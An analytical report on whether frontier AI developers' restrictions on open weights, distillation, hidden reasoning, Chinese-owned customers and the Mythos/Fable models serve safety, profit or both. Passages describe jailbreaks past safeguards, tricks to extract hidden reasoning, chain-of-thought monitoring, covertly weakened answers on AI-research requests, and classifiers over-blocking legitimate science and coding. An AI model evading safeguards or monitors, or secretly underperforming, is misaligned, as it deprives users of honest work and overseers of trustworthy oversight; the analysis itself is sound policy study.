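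Anthropic does not seem to think it can rely on its current models to stay competitive. According to Mowshowitz, its prospectus describes a plan to use AI to improve AI and warns that the business will lose to its rivals if this fails. Companies have legal reasons to be pessimistic about risks in a prospectus, but this warning would be odd if keeping the weights private were enough to protect the business.

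### Why customers paid six times as much

Nagle and Yue's study is the best evidence on how customers choose between open-weight and closed models. Nagle and Yue collected daily data on prices and use from OpenRouter between May and September 2025 and matched it with benchmark scores. On average, open-weight models scored about 90% as well as closed ones on a test of graduate-level science and cost about a sixth as much. Yet closed models accounted for about 80% of the tokens used and 96% of the money spent.

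Some customers even used closed models when a cheaper open-weight model scored better on the benchmarks. For example, Qwen 235B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on tests of science and coding at about a tenth of the price, but GPT-4.1 got far more use. Nagle and Yue found that open-weight models got 63% to 88% less use than closed models with similar prices and scores.

They then estimated how much customers could have saved. For each week, they looked for closed models that had a cheaper and higher-scoring open-weight alternative. If everyone had switched, spending would have fallen by about 70%. Applied to the whole market, the saving comes to about $25 billion for 2025.

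OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market, and its customers are probably more willing than most to try different models, so that estimate may be too low. On the other hand, it leaves out the cost of switching, as Eastwood points out in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* It also treats benchmark scores as a complete measure of quality. If GPT-4.1 was more reliable in ways the tests missed, its customers may have been paying for that reliability.

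Some customers may want a large company they can sue if something goes wrong. Others may not have noticed that a better model exists, or may wrongly believe that an open-weight model running on their own computers would expose their data. Nagle and Yue cannot say how much each explanation matters. Some of the waste had nothing to do with openness, because many customers could have switched to a newer closed model that was cheaper and better than the one they were using.

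These customers could already use Qwen, so OpenAI's private weights cannot explain why they preferred GPT-4.1. Trust and habit kept them with it. The private weights do explain why their preference was so profitable for OpenAI. If the weights had been public, these customers could have bought the same model from a cheaper host.

### How long the advantage lasts

"We Have No Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI", an internal Google memo leaked in 2023, warned that open models had been "quietly eating our lunch" while the big companies competed with each other, as Nagle and Yue recount. The idea was that others could copy any new ability so quickly that no company could make much money from having it first.

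The memo was mostly right about abilities. On the science test, open-weight models took an average of 27 weeks to match the best closed model in the first half of 2024, and 13 weeks a year later. But the memo was a poor predictor of revenue for at least two years, since closed models still accounted for 96% of spending on OpenRouter in the summer of 2025.

Taboga estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% of OpenRouter's tokens in one week of January 2026 to 23% in one week of July. Their weekly use still nearly tripled, from 4.6 to 13.2 trillion tokens, but use of all other models grew much faster.

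The four companies' closed models can earn most of the revenue with 23% of the tokens. If those models cost $1.86 per million tokens and everything else cost $0.23, as in Nagle and Yue's averages for 2025, the four companies would have collected about 70% of what customers spent. This estimate is rough because prices have changed since and some of the other models are also closed. But *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, supports the general picture. It found that customers tend to use expensive closed models for their most important work and cheap open-weight models for bulk tasks.

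Falling prices also limit the moat. The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year, according to Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. It falls fastest just after a model first reaches the score, by about 66% a quarter. They suggest that companies may be able to charge extra for a new ability briefly before competition lowers the price.

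In the invented example, the price of the model's abilities would fall from $10 to $2.50 in about four months at that early rate, or in six or seven months at the average rate, even if the developer never published the weights. Private weights alone would therefore protect the high price for some months, but not for years. The safety benefit of withholding a dangerous model lasts roughly as long, since both benefits shrink when somebody else offers a comparable model.

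Profits can hold up as prices fall, though, because models also become cheaper to run. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 cost about 30 cents per question to score 75% on a hard science test. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents per question. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that this makes open-weight models less of a threat than they seem, since the leading companies keep making their own products cheaper as well as better. That requires a developer to keep improving, however. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* likewise concludes, from how soon open models catch up, that a company will find it hard to keep an advantage with a fixed level of ability and has to offer better models or better services around them.

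Investors appeared to think that the large American companies could manage this. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, shares in its Chinese competitors Zhipu and MiniMax fell by 35% and 17% over the following days, while contracts tracking the value of OpenAI and Anthropic fell by only 5% and 2%. Taboga thinks the American companies lost less value because they sell much more than a model, including coding tools, reliable service and legal guarantees. He warns that other major news moved markets on the same days, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

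Many customers also buy from more than one supplier, which makes it easier to leave any one of them. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all of its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes Matt Rogers, the chief executive of Mill, who called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating". It also mentions a consultant's client who accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month, an expense that would give any customer reason to consider alternatives. These are individual cases, but they are consistent with the shift on OpenRouter.

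### American companies and Chinese models

In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The chairmen concluded that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading American ones.

Airbnb is a good example of what publishing weights costs a developer. It runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One version helps with about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and another summarises about 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. Airbnb told the investigators that it had paid Chinese developers nothing, according to IANS. DoorDash said the same, although it had used 25 families of Chinese models. If Alibaba had kept Qwen's weights private, Airbnb would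 have had to pay to use Qwen or use something else.

Anysphere, whose programming tool Cursor competes with Claude Code, went further and built its own Composer 2 model on a base from Moonshot. If Anthropic published Claude's weights, it would face more competitors of this kind, and they would be starting from Claude itself. This weakens PitchBook's view that the tool is the moat. The tool may keep customers longer than a benchmark lead does, but it would probably keep fewer if every rival tool could run the same model.

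The chairmen worry that American businesses will become dependent on China. They say Chinese developers are making heavy losses with state support, that the new licences are a first step towards charging for what was free, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Some of this is plausible, but DoorDash's evidence suggests that the dependence is often limited. Even if Alibaba refused to publish its next model, or charged a great deal for it, Airbnb could keep using the one it has.

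The investigation gives stronger evidence that the competition exists than of how large it is. It closely examined only three companies, and the committees acknowledge that much of the use of Chinese models is hard to track. Spending is also a poor measure, because a company that runs downloaded weights on its own computers may not pay any AI developer.

American developers' moat may also depend on whether Chinese companies keep publishing strong models. If they stopped, because their subsidies ran out or because Beijing told them to, customers would have fewer cheap alternatives to each new closed model. The chairmen want American companies to publish models that businesses can download and adapt. That would reduce the dependence on China, but it would put the same pressure on the prices Anthropic and OpenAI charge.

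## Restrictions that serve safety and profit at once

A developer can delay a comparable rival model by limiting what customers do with its own model and who can become a customer. The motive for such a restriction is hard to determine, because each month of delay keeps prices up and may also keep a dangerous ability from spreading. Comparing the restriction with a narrower rule aimed only at the danger helps, because it shows what else the restriction covers.

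### Blocking distillation

Suppose a company wants its model to write better software. It sends Claude 100,000 programming problems, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This is called distillation, and it doesn't require access to Claude's weights. LawAI, which publishes legal commentary on AI, says the company can also train on the reasoning Claude writes before its answer, if it can obtain that reasoning, or have Claude grade attempts by the company's model.

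Distillation is common. Google distils its large Gemini models into the cheaper Flash versions, and academics distil commercial models for research, as Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee. Elon Musk testified in court that his company xAI had done some distillation of OpenAI's models and that AI companies generally distil each other's models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method but objects to competitors using it to acquire another laboratory's abilities in a fraction of the time and cost.

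In that post, from February 2026, Anthropic accused rival laboratories of holding 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it accused Alibaba of more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). It made the accusation in a letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, which attributed the exchanges to Alibaba's Qwen team and almost 25,000 fake accounts (Kundu, *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*).

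Those figures come to about 26 exchanges per account per day, as many as a busy programmer might have, so an AI developer would have to compare many accounts to notice anything odd. The answers may also have been very cheap for material that could improve a leading model. If each answer ran to 2,000 tokens, at $25 per million tokens (roughly what Anthropic charged for its Opus models), the whole collection would have cost about $1.4 million.

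Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's records, and the company had an interest in how Washington responded. It had confidentially filed to sell shares shortly before it wrote to the senators. In *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, Osmonbekov (2026) treats the dispute as a test of how well Anthropic can defend its moat and notes that US export controls did not cover large-scale distillation.

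The dispute over Kimi K3 began in July, when Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot "distilled Anthropic's Fable for the development of its K3 model", according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). The claim is hard to assess without seeing that information. Fable had been on sale for only about five weeks when Moonshot launched K3, and Anthropic had suspended access for part of that time. Moonshot could therefore have used Fable's answers late in training, but it must have built most of K3 without them.

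The other evidence about Moonshot is weak. An earlier model, Kimi K2.5, sometimes called itself Claude, according to Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. That could be a trace of distillation, or K2.5 could have picked up the name from the many Claude conversations posted online. Morningstar adds that K3 won praise for its innovation, but that doesn't rule out distillation, since a company can copy some abilities and invent others.

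Anthropic's safety reason, which it gave when it launched Fable, was that distillation could spread abilities close to the frontier to people who could release them without safeguards. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, Anthropic said in the letter about Alibaba that distillation would help China reach the abilities of Mythos Preview sooner.

Blocking distillation would further delay a comparable open-weight model. In the earlier invented example, withholding a hacking model averted 8 units of damage a month, so three more months of delay would avert another 24 units. In the pricing example, those months would be worth about $375 million to the developer if a distilled rival would otherwise have pushed prices down as far as rival hosts did.

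Amodei has disputed that restricting distillation serves a commercial purpose. In July 2026, in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, he called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, arguing that it takes far less computing power than training from scratch and so lets China build much better models. He also wrote that protecting American companies from competition "has never been my goal". In October, he said that distillation is not a major commercial threat to Anthropic.

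His October claim could be right if customers mostly pay for the newest model and distilled copies arrive months later. But it is in tension with the claim that distillation gives competitors powerful abilities at a fraction of the cost, since a competitor with lower costs can charge less. Amodei also had reason to reassure investors that autumn. His statement is some evidence that Anthropic's main worry isn't commercial, but it doesn't rule out a commercial motive.

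A narrower rule could target companies that hack or jailbreak APIs (use tricks to get past their safeguards). Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, argues in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that this is the real problem, and that the phrase "distillation attacks" will taint a technique that universities and businesses need. An open letter in July, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, similarly asked policymakers to separate distillation from misappropriation. The White House tried to make its own distinction, defending open-weight models while condemning covert copying, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

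The industry usually draws the line at commercial competition. Toner says people largely accept distillation by researchers who are not building a commercial competitor. But a professor who distils a hacking model and publishes the weights could do great harm, while a competitor who keeps its distilled model behind strong safeguards might do very little, so a rule meant to prevent harm would restrict the professor more.

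### Which requests Fable 5 hands to a weaker model

Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has the same weights as the restricted Mythos 5 but more safeguards. When its classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. Business customers who connect through the API get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback. Anthropic said the safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions.

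Distillation differs from the other subjects because a distiller's requests may all be harmless, and the danger depends on what the distiller builds. A single answer about a virus, by contrast, can be dangerous in itself. Fable's other classifiers already stop a distiller from collecting its best answers on hacking and biology, so the safety case for a distillation classifier depends on whether a model can learn dangerous abilities from harmless answers. That is plausible for hacking, because a model that learns to write excellent software has learned much of what an attacker needs.

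The cybersecurity and biology safeguards are hard to explain by profit. At first, Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, including many from legitimate scientists. The safeguards also interfered with ordinary programming. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its safety report on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, shows that they interrupted about a fifth of Fable's attempts on a test of coding tasks. Fable scored 84.3%, compared with 88% for Mythos. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 83.4%, so Anthropic had given up most of its lead in a market where customers compare such scores.

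It also annoyed customers. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interruptions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, it said medical and biology questions would trigger 85% fewer interventions, and some users would see about 60% fewer for cybersecurity. Anthropic had said in June that it was starting cautiously and would narrow the safeguards later, so the change fits both that plan and pressure from customers.

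### Fable 5's limit on AI research

Anthropic also limited Fable's help with building frontier language models, such as designing AI chips or the systems that spread training across many computers. At first it did this without notifying the user. Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would weaken the answer, for example by altering the user's prompt or adjusting the model's internal activity. Anthropic disclosed the policy in the 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

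Researchers found the passage within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic's usual supporters objected as well as its critics. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety had been "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Anthropic apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It began sending these requests visibly to Opus 4.8, as it did with the others.

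Hiding the limit may have made it harder for a rival to learn what triggered it. But an honest researcher who got a poor answer also could not tell whether Fable was unable to do better or Anthropic was holding it back. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert asked why AI research did not get an open classifier like the other subjects, and took the difference as a sign that Anthropic was protecting its position. Anthropic adopted the open classifier two days later, which greatly weakened that argument. Lambert welcomed the change but said it did not fully restore trust.

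The limit itself remained. Anthropic said it imposed the limit because it worried about speeding up AI development in general and about helping developers whose systems would be as risky as its own without equally good safeguards. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic still uses its best model for its own research, so the frontier keeps advancing and Anthropic's lead over everyone else grows.

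Howard's objection answers the worry about overall speed well, because Anthropic's research adds to that speed. It is weaker against the worry about careless developers, since Anthropic may be more careful than some of them. But the classifiers are triggered by what users are trying to build, so they treat a rival with excellent safeguards the same as one with none.

Anthropic's own tests also supported this limit less strongly than the limits on biology. The company concluded that Mythos 5 did not seem close to replacing its researchers and had not doubled the pace of its AI progress. By contrast, it treated the model as able to significantly help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons. There is a case for restricting a model's use in AI research before the model becomes very good at such work, but Anthropic admitted it was unsure how severe the risk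 was.

Anthropic calls these restrictions "competitive use safeguards" in one heading of the system card, though the phrase might describe the forbidden use rather than the motive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thinks the limit probably has both competitive and safety motives, and that Anthropic is entitled to both. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, would rather Anthropic dropped this category of refusals altogether.

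A narrower rule would let developers use Fable for AI research if they met a published safety standard. Preferably, someone other than Anthropic would check that they met it. Anthropic already gives some vetted security organisations access without the usual cybersecurity safeguards, and at Fable's launch it planned a similar programme for biologists.

### Fable 5's data retention

Some businesses had arranged for Anthropic not to keep their requests or the model's answers. With Fable 5, Anthropic ended that option and began keeping all traffic for 30 days, even when customers used the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. It said it would not train on the data, would log every time an employee looked at it, and would delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

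The safety reason for storing requests is strong, because Anthropic can spot an attack split into innocent-looking pieces only if it keeps the requests long enough to compare them. Anthropic also wants to catch people who steal a company's login details and send requests in that company's name. Stored traffic could help detect distillation too.

A developer could in principle profit from seeing so much customer data, but Anthropic had promised not to use it that way, and it lost business because of the rule. Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable because of the policy, according to TokenKarma's account of The Verge's reporting. Banks and hospitals had written their privacy rules and client contracts around the old arrangement, so even those willing to accept the change had to spend time and money on it.

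Anthropic announced a compromise alongside Fable 5.1. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that customers will be able to store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems will still search the data for signs of misuse, but they will send any warnings to the customer, and no Anthropic employee will need to read the data. More than 100 companies helped design the system. This is close to the narrower rule one would want, because it keeps most of the monitoring while giving Anthropic much less access to private information.

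It weakens the safeguard when a customer is itself the source of the misuse, because sending the warning to that customer may achieve little. Anthropic says its usual enforcement systems still apply, which should help with the most obvious cases.

Competition seems to have hastened the compromise. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, attributes the change to resistance from businesses. Willing's headline somewhat overstates the change, because the 30-day rule was still the default as of November, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, although eligible customers could go back to having nothing stored until the new system was ready.

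That temporary exemption is awkward for Anthropic, which had said that effective detection requires stored data and then waived the requirement for some customers before the replacement was widely available. Perhaps it judged that established companies were unlikely to attack anyone, though thieves can steal those companies' login details. The exemption suggests that Anthropic wanted the safeguard but was willing to sacrifice only so much for it.

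### Contracts that forbid competing models

Before Fable, Anthropic relied mainly on its contracts to restrict AI research by rivals. Its terms of service forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing models. In *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, mkotlikov writes that the usage policy also bans distillation, and finds this hypocritical because Anthropic trained its own models on the open internet. OpenAI has long had a similar ban on using its models' output to build competitors.

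These terms work like any other contract. If Anthropic catches a customer breaking them, it can close the account or sue. A supplier benefits commercially from stopping its customers from becoming its rivals. Anthropic's safety argument, as with Fable's limit on AI research, is that competitors may build dangerous systems with weaker safeguards.

But the terms are badly designed for that purpose. A startup that used Claude to help build a small, harmless chatbot could be in breach because the chatbot competes with Claude. A laboratory that used Claude to build a specialised model for designing viruses might not be competing with Anthropic, so other rules would have to stop it.

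Those most likely to obey Anthropic's terms, such as cautious American companies that consult their lawyers, are also the least worrying. The terms won't deter someone with 25,000 fake accounts. Anthropic recognised this when it said that it needed classifiers to stop "the actors most willing to violate these terms". Musk's testimony suggests that the terms may not deter even a large American company. They still have some safety value, because they give Anthropic clear grounds for closing a distiller's accounts. But a ban on fake accounts would provide those grounds in the worst cases without restricting honest competitors.

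A contract aimed at preventing danger would forbid customers from using Claude to build models with specified abilities, such as developing cyberattacks, unless they kept those models behind adequate safeguards. It would apply to academics and charities as well as companies, and it would allow harmless chatbots.

### Hidden reasoning

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. If someone asks whether to repair or replace a boiler, the model may estimate the costs and correct a mistake before giving its advice. OpenAI introduced this kind of model in September 2024 with o1, and showed users a summary of the reasoning but not the original.

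*Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) lists competitive advantage among the factors OpenAI weighed in deciding to hide its model's reasoning from users, along with user experience and the option of monitoring the reasoning. OpenAI hoped to read the reasoning for signs that a model was, for example, trying to manipulate a user. It said this would work only if it did not train the model to make its reasoning polite or acceptable, and it did not want to show users reasoning that hadn't been trained that way.

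OpenAI could monitor the model's reasoning even if users could read it too, so monitoring alone doesn't justify hiding it. But if millions of people saw every rude or alarming passage, OpenAI would be under pressure to train the model not to produce such passages, and that training might hide the model's problems instead of fixing them. Raw reasoning might also contain dangerous details that the model leaves out of its final answer.

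The commercial argument for hiding a model's reasoning is simpler. Reasoning is better training material for a rival than answers alone because it shows how the model reached them. Lambert assumes that reasoning is "disproportionately effective" for passing on a model's behaviour. According to Morningstar, Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of using thousands of unauthorised accounts to replicate Claude's reasoning for training.

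Leading laboratories were still guarding their models' reasoning in 2026. Lambert thinks they work hard to stop the tricks that make a model reveal its reasoning, but cannot stop all of them without making the model less intelligent. He presents this as a hypothesis, based partly on how little the companies have disclosed. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, by contrast, can read everything it writes.

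Hiding the reasoning also has a safety drawback, because outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic reported that the reasoning of Mythos 5 was denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, and the public has to rely on that report. There is some outside testing, and the system card includes findings from AISI on how well people can monitor the model's reasoning.

A developer concerned only with danger could filter out harmful passages and show the rest. It could also let approved researchers read the original, which would allow outside checks without putting much pressure on the developer to tidy it up. Filtering would be imperfect. The remaining text would also still help distillers, so a developer that considers distillation dangerous would have a safety reason to withhold it. But OpenAI called the factor competitive advantage, and there is little reason to think it meant safety.

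### Companies controlled from China

Anthropic does not offer Claude in China. In September 2025 it extended this rule to companies elsewhere that are more than half owned by firms based in China or another country it does not serve. A software company in Singapore could lose access because its parent is in Shanghai.

In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force companies controlled from China to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, wherever they operate. It said these companies could use its models for military purposes or to advance their own AI through distillation. It also mentioned their ability to compete globally with American technology companies, so here, too, a commercial concern appears beside the security ones.

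The rule denies Chinese AI developers an easy way to study and copy Claude, so a company interested only in profit might exclude Alibaba. But such a company would have less reason to turn away a Chinese-owned car maker or games studio that only wants to buy tokens. Amodei said in February 2026 that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That was a large sum for a company that had earned $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025.

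A reputation for taking a hard line on China could indirectly benefit Anthropic's business by helping it with the US government, which is a customer as well as a regulator. However, Anthropic was in a public dispute with the Department of Defense early in 2026, so the reputation cannot have earned it much goodwill there.

Ownership is a crude guide to how dangerous a customer is. The rule excludes the games studio but not a criminal gang based in Europe. It is also fairly easy to evade, if Anthropic is right that Alibaba's staff used thousands of fake accounts months after the rule took effect. With a narrower rule, Anthropic could exclude military suppliers and AI developers but serve other Chinese-owned businesses and monitor them closely. Anthropic might reply that it cannot know how a subsidiary would respond to an order from Beijing. That worry is reasonable for the most capable models,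 but much weaker for older ones that are no better than the open-weight models a Chinese company can already download.

### Comparing the restrictions

| Restriction | Danger it is meant to prevent | Commercial gain | Narrower rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking distillation | Copies of dangerous abilities without safeguards | Slower and costlier competition | Stop fake accounts, jailbreaks and the copying of dangerous abilities |
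| Fable 5's limit on AI research | Faster AI development, especially by careless developers | Rivals lose a strong research tool | Admit developers that meet a safety standard |
| Fable 5's data retention | Attacks spread over many requests or accounts | Little, and it put off customers | Let customers store the data |
| Terms against competing models | Rivals with weaker safeguards | Customers cannot easily become rivals | Forbid only dangerous models without safeguards |
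| Hidden reasoning | Harmful details, and pressure to tidy up reasoning that developers monitor | Distillers lose valuable training data | Filter harmful passages and show the rest |
| Excluding Chinese-controlled firms | Military use, spying and distillation | AI rivals lose access, but Anthropic loses sales | Exclude AI developers and military suppliers |

The terms against competing models are the hardest to explain by safety alone, because they depend on whether a product competes and hardly at all on whether it is dangerous. Fable's limit on AI research is the next hardest. Anthropic had a safety argument for the limit, but applied the limit to careful and careless rivals alike, and had found much stronger evidence of danger in biology. Safety alone cannot explain OpenAI's decision to hide reasoning either, since OpenAI said that competition was part of it.

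Data retention is the hardest restriction to explain by profit alone, because it drove away customers for no clear commercial return until Anthropic softened it. Profit also doesn't easily explain why Anthropic turned away Chinese-owned companies that posed no competitive threat. Blocking distillation fits the safety and profit motives most evenly. A company would try to catch the 25,000 fake accounts whether it cared only about dangerous copies or only about cheap ones. The motive would mainly affect how it treated a careful competitor that asked for permission.

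## The withholding of Claude Mythos in 2026

Fable 5 has restrictions, but anyone can buy it. In the nine weeks before Fable 5's release, Anthropic withheld an earlier model of the same class, Claude Mythos Preview, from nearly everyone. Companies seldom decline to sell their best finished product, which raises the question of whether Anthropic's stated reason was the real one.

### From internal use to general sale

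Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview widely on 24 February 2026. The company had first spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage its internal systems, a precaution it had never taken before, according to the model's system card. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reports that outsiders learned of Mythos in March through a data leak.

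On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It would give selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners: Google, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Cisco, Broadcom, Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got the model.

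Anthropic promised the participants up to $100 million in free use, or about $2 million each on average. After that, they would pay $25 per million tokens they sent and $125 per million tokens the model wrote. Anthropic also gave $4 million to groups that work on open-source security. Its terms allowed the partners to use the model only for cybersecurity work. It monitored their use but did not block any requests, because it wanted defenders to have the model's full abilities.

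The danger Anthropic described was fairly narrow. In the system card, it judged the overall risk of catastrophe to be low and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous models, had not required it to withhold Mythos. Withholding the model anyway could be read as extra caution, but a discretionary decision also leaves more room for other motives than a rule written in advance would.

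Later in April, Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos. The White House objected, citing security and a shortage of computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic evidently overcame the objection, because on 2 June it announced about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, and each maintained code on which a successful attack would be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new group included suppliers of power, water and healthcare, which had barely featured in April.

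In the same post, Anthropic said that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. A week later it put Fable 5 on general sale. Anthropic and outside testers had been probing Fable's safeguards for weeks, so the company must have known on 2 June that a release was close.

The two positions don't quite contradict each other. Anthropic had said that the safeguards needed to be both strong and precise. Fable's were strong but imprecise, and blocked a good deal of harmless work. Anthropic seems to have decided that it could sell the model without waiting for precise safeguards. Still, anyone who read the 2 June post would have expected a longer wait.

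### The government's order of 12 June

Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the less restricted version that Anthropic had given to Glasswing partners. The order applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and it included Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

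The warning had come from Amazon. Its researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials about it, according to Sy and Hudgins in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. Amazon is one of Anthropic's biggest backers and sells access to Claude, so the warning could have hurt its own interests.

Anthropic thought the government had overreacted. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular program and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

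This was an argument about marginal risk, and sceptics had been making a similar one against Anthropic since April. They asked why Anthropic should withhold Mythos if other models could already find the same flaws. Anthropic's best answer is that it was most worried about Mythos's ability to build exploits, whereas the Amazon technique only found flaws. The distinction is reasonable, but the answer needs good evidence that Mythos was unusually capable of building exploits.

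On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some government organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards against the weakness that Amazon found, according to *Fable's return and fallout*. Access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. The added safeguards suggest that the weakness was worth fixing, but Anthropic would probably have fixed even a minor one to get its best product back on sale.

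Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that officials also asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to vetted partners at first. A restriction that the government requests is poor evidence of a company's own motives, so April's decision about Mythos is better evidence of those motives than most of what followed.

### What each explanation predicts

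Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos has four main explanations. The model may have been too dangerous to sell, or Anthropic may have wanted publicity, lacked the computers to serve everyone, or wanted to stop rivals from copying the model. All four could be partly true, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Who gets access first | When everyone else gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Defenders of widely used software | When safeguards can block attacks, with the unguarded version still restricted |
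| Publicity | Famous organisations, amid dramatic claims that outsiders cannot check | Soon, while people are still paying attention |
| Shortage of capacity | A small number of customers, probably those who pay most | When Anthropic has more computers or a cheaper model |
| Preventing copying | Organisations that do not build rival models | As late as possible, with strong protection against distillation |

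### How dangerous Mythos was

Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits 181 times. The company's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts at the same task. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight, and had a complete, working exploit by morning.

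Almost all of the 181 successes used the same two flaws, and the test left out some of the defences that protect a real browser, as Anthropic acknowledged in the system card. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos still did better than earlier models. Altogether it exploited four flaws, compared with one for Opus 4.6. In a separate case, it chained four flaws to break out of a browser and then through the operating system's defences, which is much closer to what a real attacker needs.

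Anthropic also said that Mythos had found thousands of severe, previously unknown software flaws. Outsiders could check very little of this in April, because software makers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the flaws and Anthropic could not responsibly publish the rest. Anthropic had asked security contractors to review 198 of the model's reports, and they gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases. It also published cryptographic hashes (digital fingerprints) of some findings it had not released. Outsiders could use these to confirm later that Anthropic hadn't changed the findings, but not to judge whether the findings were important.

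At least one of Anthropic's public examples was less alarming than the announcement made it seem. Mythos found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video, that automated tools had missed after testing the same line of code five million times. The announcement mentioned this flaw right after saying that many of the flaws were critical, but Carlini and colleagues say in their technical account that it was not critical and would be hard to exploit. The example is better evidence of Mythos's skill at finding obscure mistakes than of how dangerous those mistakes were.

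Epoch AI reviewed all the public evidence in June, and its central finding supports Anthropic. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 at building exploits, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal because testers had used an early version of Mythos that was close to GPT-5.5. Glasswing partners received a much stronger version. Several of the older tests were also too easy to show the difference between the models.

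Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding flaws. In April, after the announcement, 21 large organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws than their 2025 average, and in May they recorded 262% more. But they were also spending far more on finding them. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for under $20,000. At that price, Anthropic's $100 million in credits would pay for about 5,000 such searches. An older model might also have found many flaws with that budget.

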